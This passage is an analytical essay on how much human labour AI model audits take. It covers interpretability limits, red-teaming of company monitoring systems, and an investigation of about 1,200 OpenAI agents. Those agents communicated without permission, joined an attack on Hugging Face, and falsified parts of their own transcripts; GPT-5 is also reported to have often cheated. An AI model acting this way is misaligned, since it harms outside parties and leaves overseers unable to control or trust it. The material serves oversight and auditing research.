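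The researchers got little further with the original model. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so there was no small group to study separately. If 16 auditors took one neuron each, most would be waiting for the others' results. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their own model. Small errors in their approximations also grew as they moved to more complicated neurons. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match random sampling on this model, and it expects a complete explanation to be harder still.

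The 22-neuron model shows one way to do the task but doesn't establish that the trained model works the same way, so ARC does not count it as an explanation of the trained model. The artificial curve detectors are better evidence of how the original network works, because they followed InceptionV1's own arrangement of neurons and the researchers could compare each one with its original. But they matched only approximately, and ARC would want the explanation to account for the remaining errors too.

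### Why an auditor may need less

An auditor can measure a model's accuracy by running it, without understanding how it works. Testing the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A partial explanation can also settle a narrow question. If the only worry were that the model ignored the latest number, the five neurons in the table would be a good reason to think it doesn't, and a few test lists could confirm this.

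ARC focuses on failures too rare to show up in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are true at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew how the network was built could measure each condition separately and multiply the probabilities, which would take about three million runs. The strict standard is therefore excessive for ordinary errors but reasonable for dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

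Tiny networks could also be a misleading guide to large ones. If Olah was right that weak models have muddled features, a model with 16 neurons should be especially hard to understand. A single feature of a large language model may well be easier to describe than neuron 6. But large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of a large model would have to cover calculations like these along with everything else it does.

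### A puzzle from Jane Street

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that resembles an auditor's task. Solvers received a complete neural network, including all its weights, and had to work out what it did. The network returned 0 for almost any text they entered. Jane Street later described how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle after his roommate had tried for two nights and given up.

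Alex could tell immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all the weights were whole numbers. He worked out that the last two layers checked whether 16 numbers from earlier in the network matched a fixed list. But the network had about 2,500 layers of weights, and after hours of searching them he had found no readable circuits.

He then turned the network into a set of constraints for a computer to solve. He merged neurons that only copied values and made similar simplifications, which reduced the problem from around 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still never finished. He tried another type of solver on a version with 200,000 variables. After a day it had reduced them to 20,000, but then it stopped making progress.

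After many days, Alex asked himself what sort of network a person would design for a puzzle. He reasoned that it would probably contain a calculation that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns a text into a scrambled number of fixed length. The widths of the layers repeated in 32 identical cycles, which also suggested a hash function. He ran several common hash functions on the same text and found that MD5 gave the numbers he saw in the network.

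Knowing the algorithm helped Alex find a real fault in the network, which gave the wrong hash for any text longer than 32 characters. He matched its neurons to the variables in an ordinary MD5 program and followed both calculations to the point where they diverged. A circuit in the first seven layers was storing the length of the text incorrectly. The search took him about two days. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the fault was unintentional.

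Alex still did not know which text would make the network return anything other than 0. He eventually found it by trying pairs of English words. This worked because the designers had made the answer easy to guess and left hints about its form. If they had used a long random password, he could have understood every neuron and still not found it. An auditor looking for a secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour in a model could face the same problem.

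The account gives no total for the time Alex spent, and it describes a solver who succeeded. It is also better evidence about designed networks than trained ones, because Alex made progress by guessing a designer's intentions and found the fault by comparing the network with a known algorithm. The auditor of a trained model usually has no designer's plan to guess and no correct version to compare it with.

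### Limits from complexity theory

The hash function is hard to reverse even for someone who can see every step of the calculation. Complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows, can establish similar limits for questions about a network's internals. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) considered the basic question of whether, for a given input and number u, some group of at most u neurons produces the same output as the whole network without the rest.

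An auditor could try every possible group, but a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ groups, so each extra neuron doubles the work. The three researchers proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is also NP-hard if the group has to match the whole network on every input.

The proof by Adolfi and colleagues converts another hard problem into a question about a neural network. The problem is to determine whether a large set of people includes k who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. In this network, a group of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons is enough to reproduce the output exactly when k such people exist. For five people, that is 17 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits in any network would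 therefore also solve the problem about acquaintances quickly, and no fast method for that problem is known.

The result applies to people as well as machines, and hiring more people helps little because each added neuron doubles the number of groups to check. If one person could check every group in a network of a certain size, 1,000 people working in parallel could, in the same time, check a network with about ten more neurons, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

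*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions about circuits. Many remain intractable even for shallow networks, or when an approximate answer would do. Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a sufficient group of neurons that includes at least one it cannot do without, even if others are superfluous. One simple method, for a given input, is to switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change are sufficient, and the last one switched off is indispensable to that group. For InceptionV1 this would take at most about 10,000 runs.

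These worst-case results prove that every efficient method fails on some networks, but the networks in the proof are artificial. Training might produce networks that are much easier to explain, with repeated patterns and separable modules. Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach because too little is known about real networks to assume anything more favourable. They also think experiments suggest that real problems are at least as hard, though the theorems do not establish this. Alex's solver was also working on an NP-hard type of problem, and it eliminated 90% of the variables in a day before it reached the core that it could not simplify.

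In practice, researchers use methods that run in a reasonable time and give up the guarantee of finding the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. An auditor could be misled by a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on the inputs tested but fails on others. Adolfi and colleagues note that existing methods often give conflicting results and often find circuits that do not faithfully represent the model.

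### What researchers expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. He compared this kind of diagnosis to a medical scan. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei's main evidence was the speed of recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial language model, and had begun tracing how features combine. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. But researchers had found only a small number of such circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. He also thought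 that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. If two readers each spent half an hour on every feature, describing a billion features would take about 556,000 person-years, not including the time needed to study the connections between them.

A scan could find most of a network's problems without a complete explanation of it, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding every cell. The comparison holds only if dangerous traits leave signs that people can learn to recognise. Amodei did not promise that anyone would read a whole network, and he acknowledged that AI might become extremely powerful by 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

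Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had moved in the opposite direction. According to the introduction to his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" and saw no path to understanding a model's thoughts deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. In the interview itself, Nanda said that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would still be extremely helpful, but that nobody should expect interpretability to be enough on its own. One reason, Wiblin suggested, is that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

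Nanda also described how a persuasive explanation can be wrong. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, it gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had instead added a much stronger fact without removing the original. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer "Rome". The original test had ruled out some explanations but not this one. An auditor who made the same mistake might approve a model that still contained dangerous knowledge, believing that an edit had removed it.

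About ten people were working on circuits when Olah counted them, and by the time of the interview the field had grown to a couple of hundred. This growth resembles the proposal for 1,000 auditors on a smaller scale, and during it one of the field's leading researchers became less hopeful of full understanding. This is weak evidence about what a larger workforce could do, because the models had also grown enormously and most of the researchers were inventing methods rather than carrying out a systematic audit.

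ARC still aims for full understanding but no longer requires people to understand the result. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical explanation written in a formal language, possibly as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take no more computation than training the network did. The ratio of explanation cost to training cost would then be about 1, compared with Shah's 50,000 for human labour.

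This plan depends on two assumptions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director thought it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gave less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. The director put the chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete at about 10%. The director also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would know within 6 to 12 months.

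The director believes in good explanations because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found them eventually. When physicists meet something they can't explain, they "throw grad students at it until it makes sense". Olah's suggestion of throwing more people at neural networks is very similar. But the director thinks a model with trillions of parameters is far beyond anything mathematicians have attempted by hand, and ARC wants to find its explanations with the same kind of automatic search that trains the models.

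## What audits of a single question take in practice

Olah argued for limited audits by comparing them to medicine, where a doctor doesn't need to analyse a patient's foot to treat a heart problem. But an auditor may first have to find the relevant part of the network, whereas a doctor already knows where the heart is.

### Knowing where to look

The earlier estimate for a model with a million features, 5,190 person-years or $1.3 billion, gives an idea of the savings. Suppose only 1,000 of the features relate to deception, and the auditors know which ones.

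1,000 features × 2 people × 0.5 hours = 1,000 hours

1,000 features × 100 connections × 5 minutes ≈ 8,300 hours

The total is about 5.2 person-years, or $1.3 million, which is a thousandth of the original cost. Five people could finish in a little over a year.

If the auditors don't know which features to study, they may first have to read all one million. At the same rate, that takes 556 person-years before anyone checks a connection. The total is then about 560 person-years, or $140 million, so the narrower question cuts the labour by a factor of nine instead of 1,000. Software could write rough descriptions of the features for people to skim. At ten seconds each, a million descriptions would take one person about a year and a half. This is affordable, but the auditors would miss any feature whose role in deception wasn't apparent from its description.

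Even in medicine the boundaries are not perfect, since an infection that starts in the foot can reach the heart. An auditor who ignores 99.9% of the features assumes that none of them matters to the question.

A narrow audit also does not check for other faults. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault involving deception and, independently, a 10% chance of a serious one of another kind. The chance of at least one is 19%. Auditors then look for deception, using a method that would detect such a fault 80% of the time, and find nothing.

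chance of a deception fault after a clean result = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

The chance of the other fault is still 10%, so the chance of at least one has fallen only to 12%. Even a perfect audit for deception would have lowered it only to 10%. The person deciding whether to release the model could easily think the whole model had been examined thoroughly, when the audit covered only deception.

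Choosing the question matters as much as answering it, and choosing well can take more kinds of expertise than one team has. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that evaluating a model properly takes experts in subjects as different as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. A team that investigates only cybersecurity can do without a mental health expert, but it then lacks the person most likely to notice that the model gives dangerous advice to someone in distress.

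In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah suggested another use for audits that catch only some faults. If auditors examined a series of increasingly powerful systems, society would get a sense of how common safety problems were, even if nobody could be confident of catching them in the final system. This would require knowing how much work went into each audit. If one team finds two faults in a week and another finds six in three months, the second model isn't necessarily worse.

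### The labour behind recent audits

Some figures are available from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, for example by running commands and writing code. The figures describe only METR's practice, and other evaluators may work differently.

METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, gives the labour for two exercises at AI companies. In the first, published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the second, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. At $250,000 a person-year, the labour comes to about $14,000 at Anthropic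 and $29,000 at OpenAI.

These exercises tested the safeguards around models, so they are audits only in a loose sense. They still matter for decisions about the models, because a company may rely on monitoring to catch an agent that misbehaves. One person found several vulnerabilities in three weeks, which also suggests that the system had not yet been examined enough for faults to become hard to find.

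METR has also examined models more directly. In the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist that helped METR judge whether the results were misleading. In June 2026, METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks (METR, 2026). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main concern was a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

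Other work assesses a developer's argument that its model is safe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined whether Anthropic had justified its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic had not, which does not establish that the risk was high.

The table compares these exercises with METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents, described below. A blank cell means METR's short summaries give no figure for labour, although a full report may.

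| Subject | Question | Access | Labour | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Could the model pose a catastrophic risk of loss of control? | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | | Unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but often cheated |
| Agents at four developers, February to March 2026 | Could agents start a rogue deployment? | The most capable internal models and non-public information | Four-week assessment window, number of people not given | Agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one |
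| Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | Can a tester defeat it? | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems | 1 person, 3 weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's report on automated research, May 2026 | Does the report support its conclusion? | The report and non-public material | | Not adequately |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | How capable is the model at software tasks? | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | | The measurement depended heavily on METR's methods |
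| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | What did they do during an attack, and why? | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and interviews with staff | 3 people, 6 days on site | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Can a tester defeat it? | Internal monitoring system | 2 people, 3 weeks | A number of new vulnerabilities |

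Summaries of audits often leave out how many people worked on them or for how long. METR's list of updates contains ten reviews, evaluations and red-teaming exercises from 2025 and 2026, and only two of their summaries give both figures. Those two may not be typical, since labour is easier to state for one person's three-week visit than for work that a whole organisation did alongside other projects.

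Calendar dates are easier to find but can be a poor guide to labour. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published its review on 12 March. Either one person working occasionally or ten working full time could have done this in a month. The assessment of four developers covered four weeks, but METR did not publish it until May. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the next exercise of this kind covered August to October.

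In the three exercises with complete labour figures, the auditors attacked monitoring systems or read what agents had written. None of them traced circuits, so the figures are a guide to how much labour limited audits generally take, but not to how long it takes to find the part of a network responsible for deception.

### Three people and 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation. On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation.

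METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether the agents worked together and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

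OpenAI and METR planned a two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total. They published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. Much of the remaining time went on writing and rounds of feedback and redactions from OpenAI.

The evidence was mainly a copy of the agents' message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way.

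Three people could have read the messages. At 30 seconds each, an assumed pace, 63,000 messages take 525 hours, or 175 hours per person. Many were so full of abbreviations and references to other agents' work that they made little sense by themselves, however, and the context was in the transcripts. Most of these were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A token is a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. With an average of two million tokens per transcript and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, both assumptions for illustration, the labour would be:

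1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words

1.95 billion words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 130,000 hours

That is 72 person-years, or $18 million. The three investigators would need 24 years. Olah's 1,000 people could do it in 130 hours each, which is less than four weeks and about as long as the investigation lasted. A workforce of that size would make sense for this task if it could be recruited and organised in time.

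The investigators instead gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through the transcripts in the illustration would take less than seven minutes.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps of the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to warn them. The model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up what they found. The investigators read many of the messages themselves and checked selected passages of the transcripts, usually ones the AI agents had chosen. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI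 researchers.

Three people working eight hours a day for six days comes to 144 hours of labour on site, worth about $20,000, or a twentieth of the value of the computing. The days were probably longer, and the figure leaves out the writing, but even if all three had worked full time for the whole four weeks, their labour would have cost only about $58,000. Neither figure includes the time of the OpenAI staff who collected the data, answered questions and repeated some of the analysis.

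### How they knew what was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts. The investigators asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285. They also had the full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered.

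During the second visit, the investigators found a way to estimate how much of the attack the transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, and an AI agent searched the transcripts to find who wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about attacking Hugging Face, and the agent found who wrote only three of those. A more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then traced a larger sample of about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts, which the investigators had used on both visits, covered roughly 30% of the attack activity.

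For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the message board and provided about 1,200 of their transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators repeated the test with another 100 messages, they could attribute 99 to agents in the new set. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a gap of about 5%, so "well over" may be slightly too confident. Many transcripts were also missing parts, and METR estimated that a little over 90% of the activity was recorded.

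Other auditors could use the same method whenever they have two overlapping records of what a model did. They don't need to know what is in the missing material, and checking 100 messages takes little human labour. The method would not work for anything the agents left out of both records.

The third visit also changed the findings, because the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making commands appear to return something other than their real output. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier sweep for deception had missed it. All the cases found were small tests and easy to recognise, so the damage to the evidence was probably limited. Still, the planned two-day investigation would have relied on the transcripts without discovering that agents could alter them.

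A larger team would not necessarily have found out sooner. The investigators spent much of August waiting for OpenAI to assemble the data or respond to a draft. They had already sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a more complete dataset on 3 August, and OpenAI replied that providing it would take substantial extra time. Keeping a team of a thousand people through the same wait would have cost nearly $5 million a week.

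### What they could not check

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the agents would have stopped, or done something worse, in different circumstances. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they depended on the company for the data they requested.

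Under the agreement, the investigators also did not assess whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or whether its planned remedies would work. These questions matter more than a chronology to anyone deciding whether to keep using such a model. The investigation took six days and was narrower than the independent inquiry METR had outlined in public beforehand. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

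Relying on AI agents to read the transcripts was another weakness. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found that the reviewing agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

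The AI agents did most of the reading, but the investigators could not check all of their output, either. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time in the final visit to read and use much of the result. One of these sweeps covered attempts to evade security checks, and for it they relied on examples from an earlier version with far fewer transcripts.

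The sweep for agents that thought of warning a human shows why that attention was necessary. It returned ten examples from the whole set, of which METR counted only three to six as real. None of these agents went on to warn anyone. People can easily check ten passages but not the hundreds of thousands that the model did not flag, so the sweep is much better evidence that a few agents considered warning a human than that no others did.

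The same is true of METR's finding that agents seldom tried to hide from people. The sweep found only rare, weak examples, but METR warned that it could have missed stronger ones, especially if there were only a few. The result would give little reassurance to a company worried about a single serious attempt at deception.

METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. But it also considered the investigation completely infeasible without the agents in the time available. In August 2026, three people could not have finished the reading themselves, and people could only partly check the agents' faster reading. The section "Whether machines can do the auditors' work" discusses whether further AI progress will remove the need for human readers.

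### The people and money available

Together, the three exercises with complete labour figures took nine person-weeks and 18 person-days, or about a quarter of a person-year. Olah's workforce would supply that much labour in about half an hour. Audits at this scale need far fewer than 1,000 people, but a few dozen auditors could carry out only a limited number of them, and not in much depth.

METR's staff page lists 25 people in technical roles and seven in operations, besides leadership and policy staff. Olah's 1,000 is 40 times the number of technical staff. Not all of those 25 audit models full time, because METR also researches how to measure what AI systems can do.

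In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work, its share of a roughly $38 million grant for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the 2024 grant. The new money will pay for risk assessments, investigations of incidents, and research on AI capabilities and on AI systems that help to improve themselves.

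The $71 million would pay for 284 person-years, enough to employ METR's 25 technical staff for more than 11 years or Olah's 1,000 people for about three and a half months. It is only 7% of the cost of the hypothetical $1 billion training run. Computing can add a lot to the cost of an audit. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of computing, which would have paid one auditor for 19 months. METR could afford it because AI companies let it use their models for free.

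METR is only one evaluator, and the size of the whole profession is harder to establish. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. That number is weak evidence of the profession's size, since many signatories may not audit models for a living and many auditors may not have signed. California has passed a law to create a registry of evaluators, which may give a better count.

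Developers can draw on far more people than outside auditors can. METR's technical staff would make up 0.5% of a company with 5,000 employees. In the Hugging Face investigation, the OpenAI researchers interviewed outnumbered the outside investigators three to one. Those researchers also had months of experience with the company's systems, while the investigators spent part of their six days learning how OpenAI had put the data together.

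## Whether more auditors find more faults

A workforce far larger than METR's would help only if the extra auditors noticed faults that the others missed. Studies of people who inspect software, mammograms and luggage suggest that the first few inspectors add a lot and later ones add much less if they work in the same way.

### The detection curve

Suppose that n auditors look for a fault independently and each has a chance r of spotting it. The group misses the fault only if everyone does, so:

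group's detection rate = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.3, the chance that at least one auditor finds the fault is 30% with one auditor, 83% with five and 97% with ten. If no other factors mattered, a single question would not need 1,000 auditors.

But auditors with the same training and tools may share blind spots. If half the faults were of a kind that none of them could recognise, ten auditors would find about 49% of all faults and 1,000 would find 50%.

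The formula also overestimates the share of faults found when some faults are harder to find than others. If r is 0.5 for half the faults and 0.1 for the rest, the average is still 0.3, but five auditors find 69% of the faults instead of 83%, and ten find 83% instead of 97%, because the later auditors mostly rediscover the easy ones.

A more general curve allows for a shared blind spot and measures labour in person-years, which n stands for from here on:

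d(n) = D(1 − e^(−n/T))

Here d(n) is the detection rate, and D is the ceiling it would approach if auditors had unlimited time but kept the same methods. T is the number of person-years auditors take to reach 63% of that ceiling. After three times as long, they reach 95%. T is larger for a bigger model if auditors need more time to cover it.

The table gives detection rates for two invented ceilings, with T set at two person-years.

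| Labour | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 person-years | 32% | 51% |
| 6 person-years | 48% | 76% |
| 12 person-years | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 person-years | 50% | 80% |

With the lower ceiling, doubling the labour from six to 12 person-years adds about two percentage points. Raising the ceiling to 80% adds 28 points with no extra labour. How much labour to buy also depends on the stakes, which the section "When an audit is worth its cost" covers.

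### How quickly people find faults in software

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the simple formula to 11 studies of user interfaces. In five, experimenters watched people use a product. In the other six, evaluators inspected an interface for violations of design principles. The chance that one person would reveal a given problem averaged 0.31, so five people would find 84% of the problems. But the chance ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and at 0.12 five people would find only 47%.

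The lowest value came from the largest product, a set of office programs. Tests with 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which occurred with only one user each. When so many problems turn up only once, there are probably others that nobody has found.

The studies also include three groups of evaluators who inspected the same telephone banking system. The last column applies the fitted formula to a team of five.

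| Evaluators | Chance of finding a given problem | Total problems, according to the fit | Found by five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 non-specialists | 0.21 | 12 | 8 |
| 19 usability specialists | 0.38 | 16 | 15 |
| 14 specialists in both usability and this kind of interface | 0.58 | 16 | 16 |

People with more expertise found problems faster and could apparently find more in total. On these figures, two people from the most expert group would find about 13 problems, while non-specialists would find at most 12, however many took part. The non-specialists might eventually have found more than that, because Nielsen and Landauer noticed that their model tends to underestimate totals.

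*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a similar pattern among security experts who searched a computer network for vulnerabilities. Together they found 49, and each expert found between 3 and 13. Most found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Experts who spent more time typing did not do better.

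Nielsen and Landauer also show how to estimate the number of problems that remain:

chance of finding a problem = 2 − (average found by a pair ÷ average found by one person)

total problems = average found by one person ÷ chance of finding a problem

If two auditors find ten faults each and 17 between them, the estimated chance of an auditor finding a given fault is 0.3 and the estimated total is about 33, so about 16 faults remain. Estimates from two or three people vary widely, but they become reasonably stable with about six. The method fails when auditors share a blind spot. If both find the same ten faults because neither can recognise any others, the formula gives a total of ten, wrongly implying that none remain.

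These results probably understate how hard it is to audit a neural network. An evaluator can go through a whole interface in one session, whereas no auditor could read all of a large network. A confusing menu is also fairly easy to recognise as a problem, but an auditor could look at a neuron involved in a fault and see nothing wrong.

### Rare faults and second readers

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when they are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment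 with 60 people.

Dangerous features in a network could be much rarer than 1%. If ten features out of a million belonged to a dangerous circuit, an auditor who read two features an hour would come across one about every 28 years. Most auditors would never see one and would struggle to stay alert. The effect may be weaker in audits, though, because the people in these experiments judged each image in seconds, while an auditor can spend days on one circuit.

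*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which a second searcher helped little because the two tended to miss the same targets. If their misses were independent, two searchers who each missed 30% of targets would together miss only 9%.

Chen and Howe tested an alternative in which one person searched each image but also saw many extra images with planted targets. The task was to find a faint letter T against visual noise. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained one, but the extra images raised the share to 44%. Searchers then spent an average of 23 seconds before declaring an image empty, compared with 14 seconds when they worked in pairs without planted targets. They found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from noise. A second experiment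 with imitation tumours gave a similar result.

Auditors might still accept that trade-off, since a false alarm takes some time to check and a missed fault could be much worse. The planted faults could come from the auditing game that Hubinger described, in which one researcher alters a network and another looks for the change.

Breast cancer screening gives an idea of what a second expert adds in practice. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compares eight radiologists working alone and in all 28 possible pairs. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 women. The last column shows what two readers would achieve if their misses were independent.

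| Study | Cancers found by one reader | By two readers | By two independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | 63.9% | 68.6% | 87.0% |
| *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* | 87.8% | 94.8% | 98.5% |

In the study of eight radiologists, the second reader gave about a fifth of the improvement expected if readers' errors were independent. The improvement depended on who the second reader was, because two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 additional cancers.

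Second readers also raise more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. First readers found 616 cancers, and second readers found another 82, recalling 612 more women for tests in doing so.

In code review, reviewers' expectations can matter as much as their number. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a common and easily detected vulnerability. When researchers told other developers that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant share of them found it. Reviewers may also stop too early. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment with 150 developers and two planted vulnerabilities, in which the researchers had to allow for the possibility that some developers stopped after finding one.

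### A thousand people and 12 planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, recruited 1,000 people to look for faults in an image classifier. They had trained it to make 12 strange mistakes, such as labelling any photograph that contained a fork as a cicada. The trigger was a small patch in four cases, an everyday object in another four, and an overall visual style, such as jaguar fur, in the other four.

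Nine software tools generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger. The researchers showed each tool's pictures to 100 people, and the pictures from all nine tools to another 100. Everyone tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool got people above 50%, and none worked for the style triggers. People who saw all the pictures did best, but the difference was not statistically significant.

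A larger crowd could have helped identify some of the faults. If 40% of people choose the right trigger and the rest spread their guesses evenly over the other seven options, the most popular answer in a large group will almost certainly be right. But if the pictures contain no useful sign of the trigger, adding more people will not help. The experiment is probably weaker evidence about expert auditors, since its participants answered a multiple-choice survey and could not investigate the network themselves.

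*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that tested new methods, in which one team beat the previous best score. The organisers also challenged entrants to find four secret triggers, all everyday objects. Two of the five teams found all four, two found three and one found one. The two teams that found three missed different triggers, so together they found all four. Style triggers remained hard to identify even with the new methods.

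### What 324 attackers missed

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 people, about a third as many as Olah proposed, to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's language models, and collected 38,961 attempts. The workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so the work took at most about 3,900 hours, or 2.2 person-years.

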